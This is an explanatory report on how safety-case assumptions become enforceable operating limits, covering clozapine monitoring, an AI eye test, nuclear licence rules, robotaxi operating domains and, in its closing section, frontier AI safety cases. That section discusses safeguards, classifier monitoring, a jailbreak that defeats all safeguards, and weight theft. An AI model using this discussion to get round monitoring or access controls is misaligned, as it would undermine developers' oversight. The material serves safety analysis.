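Clozapine can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it occasionally causes a dangerous fall in the white blood cells that fight infection. Patients therefore had blood tests weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. Under the REMS, doctors had to report the results, and pharmacies had to check a patient's status before dispensing.

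The risk is concentrated early in treatment. Northwood and colleagues (2024) studied more than 26,000 patients in Australia and New Zealand. They found that the weekly rate of serious cases leading patients to stop the drug peaked at about 0.13% after nine weeks and fell to about 0.001% by two years. Yet a patient who had taken clozapine safely for ten years still needed a monthly report, and a missing report could interrupt treatment that was hard to replace.

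In November 2024, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 that the reporting requirement was no longer necessary for safe use. In February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part in the REMS, and it formally ended the programme that June. It concluded that the drug's benefits would outweigh this risk without the programme, and that ending it would reduce the burden on health services and improve access.

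The FDA still recommends the blood tests, and clozapine's label still carries a prominent warning, but the system that tied each supply of the drug to a reported test result has ended. Doctors now have more discretion and can, for example, keep a patient on the drug when one test is late.

### An AI eye test with a specified camera

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR for use in a narrow context. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images, so the staff using it may be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

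| Part of the context | What the authorisation specified |
|---|---|
| Camera | The Topcon NW400 |
| Patients | Adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy |
| Users | Health care providers, with a training programme on taking good images |
| Finding | Whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy |
| Next step | Referral to an eye specialist after a positive result; another screening in 12 months after a negative one |

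The FDA also warned against using the device on certain patients, including those with persistent vision loss or previous laser treatment of the retina. Pregnant patients should not have the test either, because retinopathy can progress quickly during pregnancy and the device was not designed to assess that.

These limits largely follow the trial that supported the application, which tested the software together with the camera and the kind of staff who would use it. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%).

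Restricting which patients the software is used on matters even if it is equally accurate in everyone. In the trial, about 24% of patients had the disease, and 73% of positive results were correct. Suppose a clinic screened 1,000 people, of whom 5% had the disease. The software would correctly flag about 44 of the 50 people with the disease and wrongly flag about 100 people without it, so only about 30% of positive results would be correct.

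The authorisation made some of these assumptions binding on the manufacturer, which had to supply the training programme, test how well the training worked, and put the limits and warnings in the labelling. The manufacturer also needed a protocol for judging which technical changes could affect safety. This requirement was narrower than the pre-agreed change plans the FDA now accepts for AI devices.

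The conditions are less binding on the clinic. As with drugs, US law doesn't stop a doctor from using a legally marketed device for a purpose not on its label. The software can reject a blurred photograph and prompt for another, but staff have to ask the patient whether she is pregnant.

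## Checking conditions, responding to breaches and changing the limits

A binding condition protects people only if someone checks it, acts on breaches and updates it when the system changes. A clinic could stop asking eye-test patients about pregnancy without anyone outside it noticing. Nuclear operators, by contrast, have to show repeatedly that they are within their limits. They also have graded responses for breaches and several routes for changing a limit.

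### How often to check

How often to check a condition depends on how quickly it can fail. In its inspection guide, ONR suggests that staff might formally record temperatures and pressures every hour, in addition to watching them continuously, and confirm at each shift handover that essential equipment is available. Limits that apply only during reactor start-up may need checking just a few times a year, and inspections at a waste store can be years apart.

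The instructions for each check should specify what staff must look at, in which operating state, how often, and what result is acceptable. They should also name the person responsible and the records to keep.

Less frequent inspections require a larger safety margin. Suppose a waste container is safe as long as its steel wall is at least 3 mm thick. Rust removes up to 0.1 mm a year, and the gauge may read 0.2 mm too high. If inspectors come every two years, the wall must measure at least 3.4 mm at each visit, which allows 0.2 mm for the gauge and 0.2 mm for rust before the next visit. If they come every ten years, it must measure at least 4.2 mm.

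Susquehanna Nuclear's *Unit 1 Cycle 22 Core Operating Limits Report* (2020), for a reactor in Pennsylvania, applies both kinds of allowance to one limit. The shutdown margin is the amount by which the core would fall short of a self-sustaining chain reaction with every control rod inserted except the most effective one. The margin must be at least 0.38% if engineers identified that rod by calculation, or at least 0.28% if they identified it by test.

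The margin can also shrink in the months between refuellings, as the fuel and the neutron-absorbing material in it burn up. The margin measured at the start of the cycle must therefore exceed the limit by at least the largest drop that engineers predict. If they predict a drop of 0.5%, a reactor with the 0.28% limit needs a margin of at least 0.78% on the first day.

### Records and independent review

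ONR expects someone other than the person who made a record to evaluate it. A technician who copies yesterday's reading into today's log is unlikely to report it, but a colleague may notice the same figure eight days in a row. Reviewers can also spot trends, such as a temperature that is still within its limit but rising by half a degree every month.

Having independent people check a condition is not enough if they rely on the same faulty information, as the signallers in Wales did when they compared a printed list with a misleading display. Alarms that stay on for long periods cause a similar problem in nuclear control rooms, because operators can miss a genuine alarm among them. ONR wants companies to fix the defects that cause these alarms as soon as reasonably practicable.

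Companies must also review the rules themselves at regular intervals, using experience from their own site and others. A limit may no longer fit a plant that engineers have modified several times, even if staff have not breached it in ten years.

### Leading indicators for assumptions that cannot be limits

Some assumptions are outside any duty holder's control. Leveson has used the example of TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. Its designers assumed a traffic density, which pilots can't control, of no more than 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They expected traffic to stay below that density for 20 years.

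Leveson's method of assumption-based leading indicators deals with such cases in four steps:

1. Engineers analyse the hazards of the whole system, including its managers and regulators, and list the assumptions that safety depends on.
2. They pick out the vulnerable ones, meaning those that could plausibly fail during the system's life.
3. For each one, they decide how to check it and when. The check may follow a calendar or an event, such as a change of software.
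4. They decide in advance what to do if the assumption is failing, and who must do it.

For TCAS, the indicator could be a yearly count of aircraft in the busiest airspace, with a new safety analysis due once the density reaches 0.25. That would give engineers time to act before traffic exceeded the density they had designed for.

Leveson selects assumptions by whether they could fail and how bad the result would be, and puts little weight on estimates of how likely they are to fail. People tend to underestimate the probability of events they have never seen, so ranking by probability could exclude the assumptions that most need watching. Leveson's approach makes the list of assumptions to monitor longer. It also can't detect the failure of an assumption that nobody wrote down, and an indicator has no legal force of its own. Developers of automated vehicles use a related tool, safety performance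 indicators, to test the claims in their safety cases against experience on the road.

### Four pumps, three pumps, two pumps

When a check finds that a plant no longer meets a condition, shutting it down immediately is not always the safest response. ONR gives the example of emergency feed pumps, which supply cooling water if the normal supply fails.

| Pumps available | What the operating rules might allow |
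|---|---|
| Four of four | Normal operation |
| Three of four | Operation for perhaps 24 hours during planned maintenance, possibly at reduced power or with extra checks on other systems |
| Two of four | Operation for a shorter period, under further conditions |
| Time limit reached | A move to a safer state, followed by a controlled shutdown |

Running on three pumps is not a breach as long as the operators take the required actions within the time allowed. This is permitted because shutting down also creates risks by disturbing the plant and giving the operators more to do.

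As an invented example, suppose the chance of a serious accident is 1 in a million per year with four pumps, 10 in a million with three and 100 in a million with two. A day on three pumps then adds 9/365, or about 0.025 in a million. Two pumps would add the same risk in 2.2 hours, so the permitted time has to be much shorter. If shutting down and restarting adds 0.1 in a million, running on three pumps for a day while repairing the fourth adds about a quarter as much risk as shutting down. Shutting down becomes safer only if the repair takes more than about four days with three pumps, or nine hours with two.

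The time limit applies to each outage separately, so ten one-day outages in a year would add ten times as much risk as one without breaching the limit. Operators might also treat the 24 hours as an entitlement. ONR therefore expects them to start restoring the equipment immediately.

Operators will read the required actions under pressure, so the wording matters too. ONR wants plain definitions of phrases such as "seek expert advice", and wants operators to be able to reach an expert if the rules don't fit the situation.

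### Reporting and enforcement

Each British safety case should identify the operating rules whose breach the company must report. ONR wants the reporting threshold set where a breach means a real loss of control. A much lower threshold would produce many unnecessary reports of routine variation. After a breach, the company must act promptly, notify ONR and have qualified people investigate. It should also consider what the breach means for the safety cases of its other facilities.

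According to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), US law similarly requires a company whose power reactor exceeds a safety limit to notify the NRC, submit an event report and keep the records of its review for three years. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed in September 2026 to update its requirements for reporting non-emergency events and to cut routine reporting.

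When deciding the penalty for a breach, ONR considers the hazard, the company's share of the blame, how long the breach went undiscovered and whether the company had failed to learn from an earlier one. Suppose two sites exceed the same temperature limit by five degrees. At the first, a sensor fails without warning, and staff find the problem within an hour and report it. At the second, the temperature has been too high for six months because staff skipped the checks. The second site has lost control of its checking, so its compliance with other limits may also be in doubt.

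This discretion makes penalties harder to predict, but an automatic penalty for every breach would give staff a reason to hide small ones.

Sometimes a regulator agrees not to enforce a limit. Suppose a permitted outage time is about to run out and the repair needs two more hours. The rule requires a shutdown, although finishing the repair would be safer. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* covers unexpected, temporary cases like this, where compliance would force a shutdown or disturbance with no benefit to health and safety. British law offers a more formal route, in which ONR can agree to suspend an approved operating rule temporarily. A company that asks for this must justify it, state how long it will last and describe the procedures that will apply meanwhile.

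### Lawful departures in an emergency

An emergency may leave no time to ask a regulator. NRC (1982) proposed letting reactor operators depart from their licences in an emergency because companies had been reluctant to do so. The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows a reasonable departure from a licence condition or technical specification when it is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. The eCFR text for newer types of reactor licence uses the same test.

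NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that a licensed senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure, so the decision does not have to go to the company's head office. The company must tell the NRC within an hour of the departure.

Pilots have wider freedom to depart from the rules. Under 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), they need nobody's approval if an in-flight emergency requires immediate action, and they have to send the FAA a written report only if the agency asks for one. An airliner's crew of two may have only minutes to prevent a crash, so getting another person's approval would often be impractical.

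Both American rules make the departure lawful. Under British offshore law, the accused must instead prove a defence in court, which may make a cautious manager hesitate longer.

### Three levels of control over changes

An emergency departure from the operating conditions ends when the emergency does. To make a lasting change, an American nuclear company must determine which of three levels of control applies.

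#### Limits in the licence

A company that wants to change a technical specification must ask the NRC to amend its licence, which usually takes months. The 1995 amendment at Millstone took about four months.

#### Other content of the safety analysis report

A company may change the plant or procedures described in its safety analysis report without approval if the change passes the tests in 10 CFR 50.59. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* lists eight of these tests, which fall into five groups. The company needs a licence amendment if the change would:

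- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of either
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds back radioactive material
- depart from a calculation method that the safety analysis relies on.

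If the change passes every test, the company writes down why and goes ahead. It must send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months and keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

The rule covers some assumptions that never become limits, because its definition of procedures includes the operator actions and response times assumed in the report. For example, if the analysis assumes that operators start a pump within ten minutes, and the company wants to reorganise the control room so that it would take them fifteen, the company has to apply the tests even though no technical specification mentions the ten minutes. The rule works only if someone realises there is a change to evaluate, and at Millstone nobody wrote the required evaluation for 17 years.

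Small changes can also add up. Each evaluation starts from the safety analysis report as modified by earlier changes. If a 5% increase in accident frequency counted as minimal, ten such changes would raise the frequency by 63% without any of them needing approval. The NRC might notice the pattern in the company's summaries, but only after the changes were in place.

The word "minimal" relaxed the rule. Under the previous version, companies had to determine whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", and they did so inconsistently. NRC (1999) records that the Commission directed its staff to allow minimal increases in the new version.

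#### Values that change with the fuel

The third level covers limits that change with each load of fuel, such as the 17 limits that the company at Kewaunee recalculated using NRC-approved methods. The technical specifications require the plant to stay within these limits, but the numbers are in a separate document, the core operating limits report.

One of the limits in Susquehanna Nuclear's report concerns the power at which a steam film would start to form on the fuel, divided by the actual power. A higher minimum is stricter. The limit depends on how well other equipment is working, as these values for full power and maximum coolant flow show:

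| State of the plant | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|
| At least four turbine bypass valves working, control rods insert as fast as engineers realistically expect | 1.32 |
| At least four valves working, control rods slower but still acceptable | 1.36 |
| Two or more valves out of service | 1.55 |

Bypass valves let steam go around the turbine if it suddenly stops. When two or more are out of service, operators can keep running the plant but must keep a larger safety margin in case of a disturbance. A note on each graph of the operating limits gives the valve state that the safety analysis assumes, so anyone using it can see what the limit depends on.

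### Why regulators stopped approving every change

Both the American and British regulators found they were spending time on changes that hardly affected safety. By the early 1990s, American technical specifications had grown long, and changing any item in them, however minor, required an amendment. In its 1993 policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expected shorter specifications to be easier for operators to use, cause fewer disturbances from unnecessary required actions, and save work for both the NRC and the companies.

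The NRC encouraged companies to convert to the shorter format and gave priority to those converting completely. It advised companies adopting only part of the new specifications to adopt all the related requirements too, which made it harder to take only the relaxations.

EDF Energy's reactors in Britain had the same problem until 2016, when ONR reviewed its approach and decided to require approval only for changes to the rules that matter most to nuclear safety. Its inspectors could then spend their time on important changes, and the reactors came into line with the rest of the nuclear industry. This approach depends on grading the rules correctly, because the company can now change a rule wrongly graded as minor without an outside check.

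### The July 2026 proposals

The NRC proposes to let companies make more changes without prior approval. Its proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, issued on 1 July 2026, contains two amendments to 10 CFR 50.59.

The first would let a company use a probabilistic risk assessment for the tests on accident frequency and equipment malfunctions. The company could show that an increase is minimal using the estimated frequencies of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC must already have accepted the company's risk model for another use, and the model must fully cover the change. The company would also have to maintain its safety margins and layers of protection. The other six tests would stay the same.

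Using numbers could make decisions more consistent than the current mixture of calculation and engineering judgement. But the new measure is a total for the whole plant, whereas the existing test applies to individual accidents. Suppose the frequency of core damage is 10 in a million per year, and one type of accident contributes 0.1 in a million. A change that doubled the frequency of this accident would raise the total by only 1%. Few engineers would call a doubling minimal, but the change might pass under the new option.

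The second amendment concerns calculation methods. At present, a company may change part of a method without approval only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose. This restriction prevents misleading comparisons. Suppose an old method predicts that fuel cladding would reach 1,100°C in an accident, and a newer, more accurate one predicts 1,000°C for the same plant. If the company then makes a change that adds 50 degrees, the new method gives 1,050°C, which looks like an improvement on the old figure even though the change would make the cladding hotter.

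The NRC argues that the restriction now also discourages companies from adopting better software. Under the proposal, a company could change methods on its own if it had an approved programme for testing them. The programme would have to show that the software solves its equations correctly, that its predictions match reality, and how large the remaining errors could be. The NRC would have to approve the programme for each method it covers, but would no longer review every new version of the method. This could help developers of new reactor types, who will learn much from their first years of operation. It would also remove an outside check on new versions, where one mistake could affect many limits at once.

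The public comment period closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh hoped the Commission would review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Approving future updates to medical AI

AI software can change much more often than a reactor, because its manufacturer can retrain it on new data. If every significant update to a medical device needed a new FDA review, patients might wait months for an improvement. Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power in December 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application.

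FDA guidance from December 2024 describes three parts of a plan for AI software:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass and the way users will receive it.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose the manufacturer of an eye test that works with only one camera wants it to work with a second. Its plan could require a trial on 500 patients in which the software, using the new camera, detects at least 85% of diseased eyes and correctly clears at least 85% of healthy ones. If the software passes, the manufacturer can update the labelling and release the new version. If it detects only 80% of diseased eyes, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan also wouldn't cover a version that detects a different disease, because changes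 have to stay within the device's intended use.

This plan resembles a core operating limits report, since the regulator approves a procedure before anyone knows its result. But engineers calculate fuel limits using physics they have relied on for decades, whereas retrained software can improve on average while getting worse for one group of patients. The test in the plan will detect that only if it includes enough of those patients and reports their results separately.

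### How quickly each route allows change

| Route | What the regulator approves beforehand | Wait before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| US licence amendment | The new limit itself | Usually months |
| Approved UK operating rule | The altered rule itself | Until ONR approves it |
| Other UK operating rules | Nothing specific to the change | The company's own review |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | The general tests, set by regulation | The company's own evaluation; the NRC gets a summary within 24 months |
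| Core operating limits report | The calculation methods | None once the company issues the report |
| Predetermined change control plan | The types of change and the tests for them | None once the new version passes |

The last two routes are fast because the regulator did most of its work earlier, and they suit changes a company can foresee. A fuel engineer knows the limits will need recalculating at the next refuelling, and a software company may know which camera it wants to add. Neither route helps with an unexpected change. If doctors discover a new use for a device after it goes on sale, for example, the manufacturer has to apply to the FDA again.

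## Automated vehicles that must stay within an approved operating domain

A robotaxi's safety case might cover only driving on mapped city streets, at up to 45 mph and without snow. These limits make up the car's operational design domain. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the domain as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, time of day, traffic and type of road.

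The operating domain starts as an assumption in the safety case, because the test results support the case only in conditions like those tested. A regulator then makes the domain a condition of the company's permit, and engineers build it into the software. The car must detect when it is leaving the domain and either hand control to a person or reach what California calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash.

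### A limit that the car enforces

A driverless car can apply an operating limit without relying on anyone's memory, whereas a pilot has to remember the aircraft's tailwind limit, check the wind and decide not to land if it is too strong. How reliably the car stays within a limit depends on the type of limit. If the software plans routes only on an approved map, the edge of the map is almost as firm as a physical barrier. Fog is harder because the car has to recognise it. If 1% of trips ran into fog too thick for the car, and the software missed 1% of those cases, one trip in 10,000 would continue outside the approved domain without anyone knowing.

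Some systems rely on a person in the driver's seat to take over. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of new United Nations rules by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the system must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. This requirement is more cautious than Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX, which assumed the pilots would respond in time.

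### What the current rules require

The table compares four sets of rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rules | Safety case | Declared domain | Permission | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company submits a detailed description | The company certifies that the car's design prevents it from driving itself outside the domain | State deployment permit | New rules since April 2026, with some parts phased in |
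| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Further regulations will settle the details | The authorisation covers particular locations and circumstances | Type approval, then authorisation | Full implementation expected in the second half of 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management | The manufacturer sets measurable boundaries that the system must recognise | Type approval; member states still control local operation | In force, with amendments from March 2026 |
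| UN Regulation 185 | A main part of the evidence for approval | The car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within it | Type approval that participating countries recognise | Not yet in force |

#### California

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety case that covers hardware and software failures, the limits of the intended design, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company must list restricted conditions, such as bad weather, and describe how the car reacts to them. It signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury.

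Before a company can apply, it must test its vehicles on public roads throughout the domain. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the minimum as 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. For heavy vehicles, each minimum is 500,000 miles.

A company with a permit needs approval before it makes any of seven changes:

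- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restricted condition
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation.

The application must include an updated safety case and, for most cars, another 25,000 miles of testing. The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that companies may have to allow for the extra time this takes when they plan technical changes.

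The list makes it easier to add a weather restriction than to remove one. It also limits repeated speed increases, because the 15 mph allowance is measured from the speed on the approved permit. A company approved for 45 mph can go to 60 without an amendment, but it needs one to go any faster. The American nuclear rule on changes has no such fixed starting point. The allowance is still large, since a car has 78% more kinetic energy at 60 mph than at 45.

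The DMV can also restrict the domain as a penalty or precaution by reducing the area, the hours or the number of cars, or by requiring a test driver on board. Emergency officials can close an area for a few hours, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

#### Britain

The British system has three parts, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Type approval covers the vehicle's technical standards. The vehicle also needs a separate authorisation, which depends on whether it can drive safely and legally without a driver. Regulators then continue to oversee it on the road.

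The transport secretary will use a statement of safety principles to judge applications. Ministers must also use the statement in a yearly assessment of how self-driving vehicles perform, according to the UK government's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles*. The consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* says the principles aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

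#### The European Union and the United Nations

Type approval covers a vehicle's design but doesn't permit a company to run a taxi service in a particular town. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the type-approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must define the operating domain's boundaries in measurable terms, and the system must anticipate leaving the domain and stop safely when it reaches a boundary. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* reports that amendments in force since 24 March 2026 made mass-market approval possible for cars that park themselves.

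The UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for two sets of rules in June 2026. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. The other, Regulation 185, provides for type approval that participating countries recognise. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

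Both depend more on the safety case, the company's safety management and on-road monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits a vehicle that will meet more situations than any test track can reproduce, but the result then depends heavily on how well assessors examine the company's argument.

California requires approval for any new area. Under the UN rules, a company may not need to change the domain when it moves into an area with conditions it has already considered, according to draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). California's rule is easier to check, while the UN approach avoids repeating work when two towns are similar.

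### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. It had concluded that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video.

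Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In November, it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

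The DMV relied on Cruise's general duties to operate safely and report honestly, and did not accuse it of leaving its approved domain. The regulator at Millstone had also relied on general duties. The Cruise accident showed that pulling over is not always the safe response to trouble. It is sensible after a minor scrape, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was.

### Floods and roadworks in 2026

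Two recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show how a car can fail to stay within suitable conditions. In one, the car detected the problem but responded badly. In the other, several cars either failed to recognise the problem or prioritised other hazards.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed. The flood in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

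That same day, Waymo used weather controls and maps to restrict its cars at times and places where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, it decided on a recall covering 3,791 vehicles. The company could act quickly because it owned all the cars and could change where they drove without bringing them into a garage. The restriction was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still working on a permanent one when it filed the report in May.

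The second recall concerned roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more cases followed on 19 April.
- Waymo's field safety committee began reviewing them on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.
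- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.
- Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June.

The Phoenix closures were planned, so a reliable feed of closures could have kept the cars away without their having to recognise a sign. But the safety case would then also assume that the feed was accurate, and a contractor who closed a ramp a day early could make that assumption false.

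### Safety performance indicators

If a company's cars fail to recognise the edge of their approved domain, the company needs to find out before someone gets hurt. UL 4600, a standard published by the American organisation UL, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address. It uses safety performance indicators to check the case against experience.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that a safety performance indicator compares a measurement with a threshold attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if there hasn't been a crash. Smooth cornering may please passengers, but a measure of it is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

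Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its cars miss no more than 1 in 1,000 cases of rain too heavy for their domain. It compares the cars' routes with weather radar and finds 4,000 such cases in a month, of which the cars missed 12. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the company would expect about four misses, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than 0.1%. The company should treat the claim as false, keep the cars off the road when heavy rain is forecast, and revise the safety case.

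With only 400 cases, a single miss gives a rate of 2.5 in 1,000, which is above the threshold, but there is a 33% chance of at least one miss even if the claim is true. Zero misses would not prove the claim either, because it takes about 3,000 cases without a miss to support a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A cautious company might restrict its cars after the first miss anyway and decide later whether the claim was wrong.

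The comparison with radar matters because a car can't log rain it failed to detect. An indicator based only on the car's records would have the same flaw as the Welsh railway display, which showed speed limits as active after the signalling system had lost them.

A single event can disprove some safety case claims. If a safety case claimed that cars never enter closed freeway ramps, the first event in Phoenix would have disproved it on 11 April, nine days before Waymo's committee began its review.

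### Conditions that sensors can't test

Software needs a number to enforce a limit such as "no heavy rain". Engineers could choose 10 millimetres an hour, though a car without a rain gauge would have to estimate the rate from its cameras or other sensors. "No deep floods" is even harder to enforce, because a camera can capture the surface of the water but not the road underneath.

Waymo's interim remedy used weather and location as proxies for water depth. This rules out many journeys that would have been safe. The proxies also fail if a burst water main floods a road on a dry day.

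Other limits depend on judgement. A domain restricted to "normal traffic" might exclude a funeral procession or a street party, but the software has no criteria for identifying abnormal traffic. Engineers can replace the phrase with limits on speed and the number of nearby pedestrians. They then need evidence that these limits exclude the situations that originally concerned them.

### Conditions that nobody listed

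California asks companies to identify "commonly-occurring or restricted conditions" and other known constraints. A rare danger that nobody has thought of won't be on the list, so the software has no boundary to detect. For example, a pedestrian can be trapped under a car on a dry, mapped street at low speed, with every declared condition met.

Companies can search for such cases in crash records and simulations, but each addition covers only a danger that someone has imagined or already met. Performance indicators have a similar gap because each tests a claim that someone must first write. Broader measures, such as the rate of hard braking or calls for remote help, may reveal a problem without identifying its cause.

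Automated vehicles can create a hazard by stopping whenever their software is unsure. A sudden storm could put every robotaxi in a city outside its approved domain within minutes, and hundreds of cars stopping at once could block ambulances. California requires companies to report immobilised vehicles every quarter, which can reveal a pattern but comes too late to help clear the road during a storm.

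## Which AI deployment assumptions can be written as limits

A robotaxi company chooses the streets its cars can use, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model has much less control over what the model is used for. The same model may answer homework questions, write software and run inside hundreds of other companies' products. The model's safety case still depends on assumptions about how people use it. Some of these can become operating conditions almost as easily as a speed limit can, while others describe things nobody can observe.

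### What AI safety cases assume about deployment

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a safety case for an advanced model should define its scope, including who can access the model and how, which changes require an updated case, how long the case stays valid, and any uses it doesn't cover, such as medical diagnosis. The paper sketches a case for a model open to anyone with a free online account. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, and for extra training that uses up to 10% of the original training computation. Beyond these limits, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

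*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller example, for an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The imagined developer claims that the risk stays below a threshold "if safeguards are kept in place" and staff follow certain policies, such as correcting a dangerous deployment within a month. The developer separately claims that the safeguards will stay in place. The first claim has the form "G given A", and the second is A. The evidence for A is thin, consisting of the developer's own policies and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards.

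The one-month policy is already close to an operating limit. In a simulation with example figures, users discover a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer could therefore take up to two months to notice and still have a month to respond.

Developers' own risk assessments contain similar assumptions. Two published in 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June. With the two papers, they cover six kinds of assumption:

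- **Access.** In April, Mythos Preview "has not been deployed for general access", so Anthropic left out the risks that depend on outside use.
- **Tools and permissions.** Mythos Preview works as an autonomous agent inside Anthropic but "does not have permission to manage access controls".
- **Safeguards and monitoring.** Against chemical and biological misuse, Anthropic relies partly on "real-time classifier guards", smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers.
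- **Volume of use.** Clymer and colleagues' example assumes that a novice gains nothing from more than three successful harmful requests a day.
- **Retraining.** Anthropic notes that a model's alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", meaning further training, so its April findings may not apply even to a similar later model.
- **Security.** In June, Anthropic also relied on "security controls against model weight theft". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's safeguards.

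### Testing the assumptions

The table applies three of ONR's tests for a sound nuclear rule to these assumptions and adds the question of who controls each one.

| Assumption | Measurable? | Unambiguous? | Practicable? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved organisations have access | Yes, from account records | Yes, with a list of names | Yes for hundreds of customers | The developer, though each customer controls its own staff |
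| The model can't change access controls | Yes, from its permissions | Yes, once the systems are named | Yes | Whoever runs the systems it works in |
| Safeguards and monitoring are on | Yes, by comparing requests received with requests screened | Only with a stated version and coverage | Yes, but they block some harmless requests | Usually the developer |
| Use stays below a set volume | Per account, but not reliably per person | Yes, with a number | Yes | The developer |
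| Nobody else retrains the model | Yes, on the developer's own servers | Yes, with a threshold | Yes | The developer, unless it releases the weights |
| The weights stay secure | Only the protective measures are | No, because "secure" depends on the attacker | Against most criminals, but less so against states | The developer controls only the defences |

Permissions come out best, since an engineer can read them from a settings file. The wording of the others needs more care.

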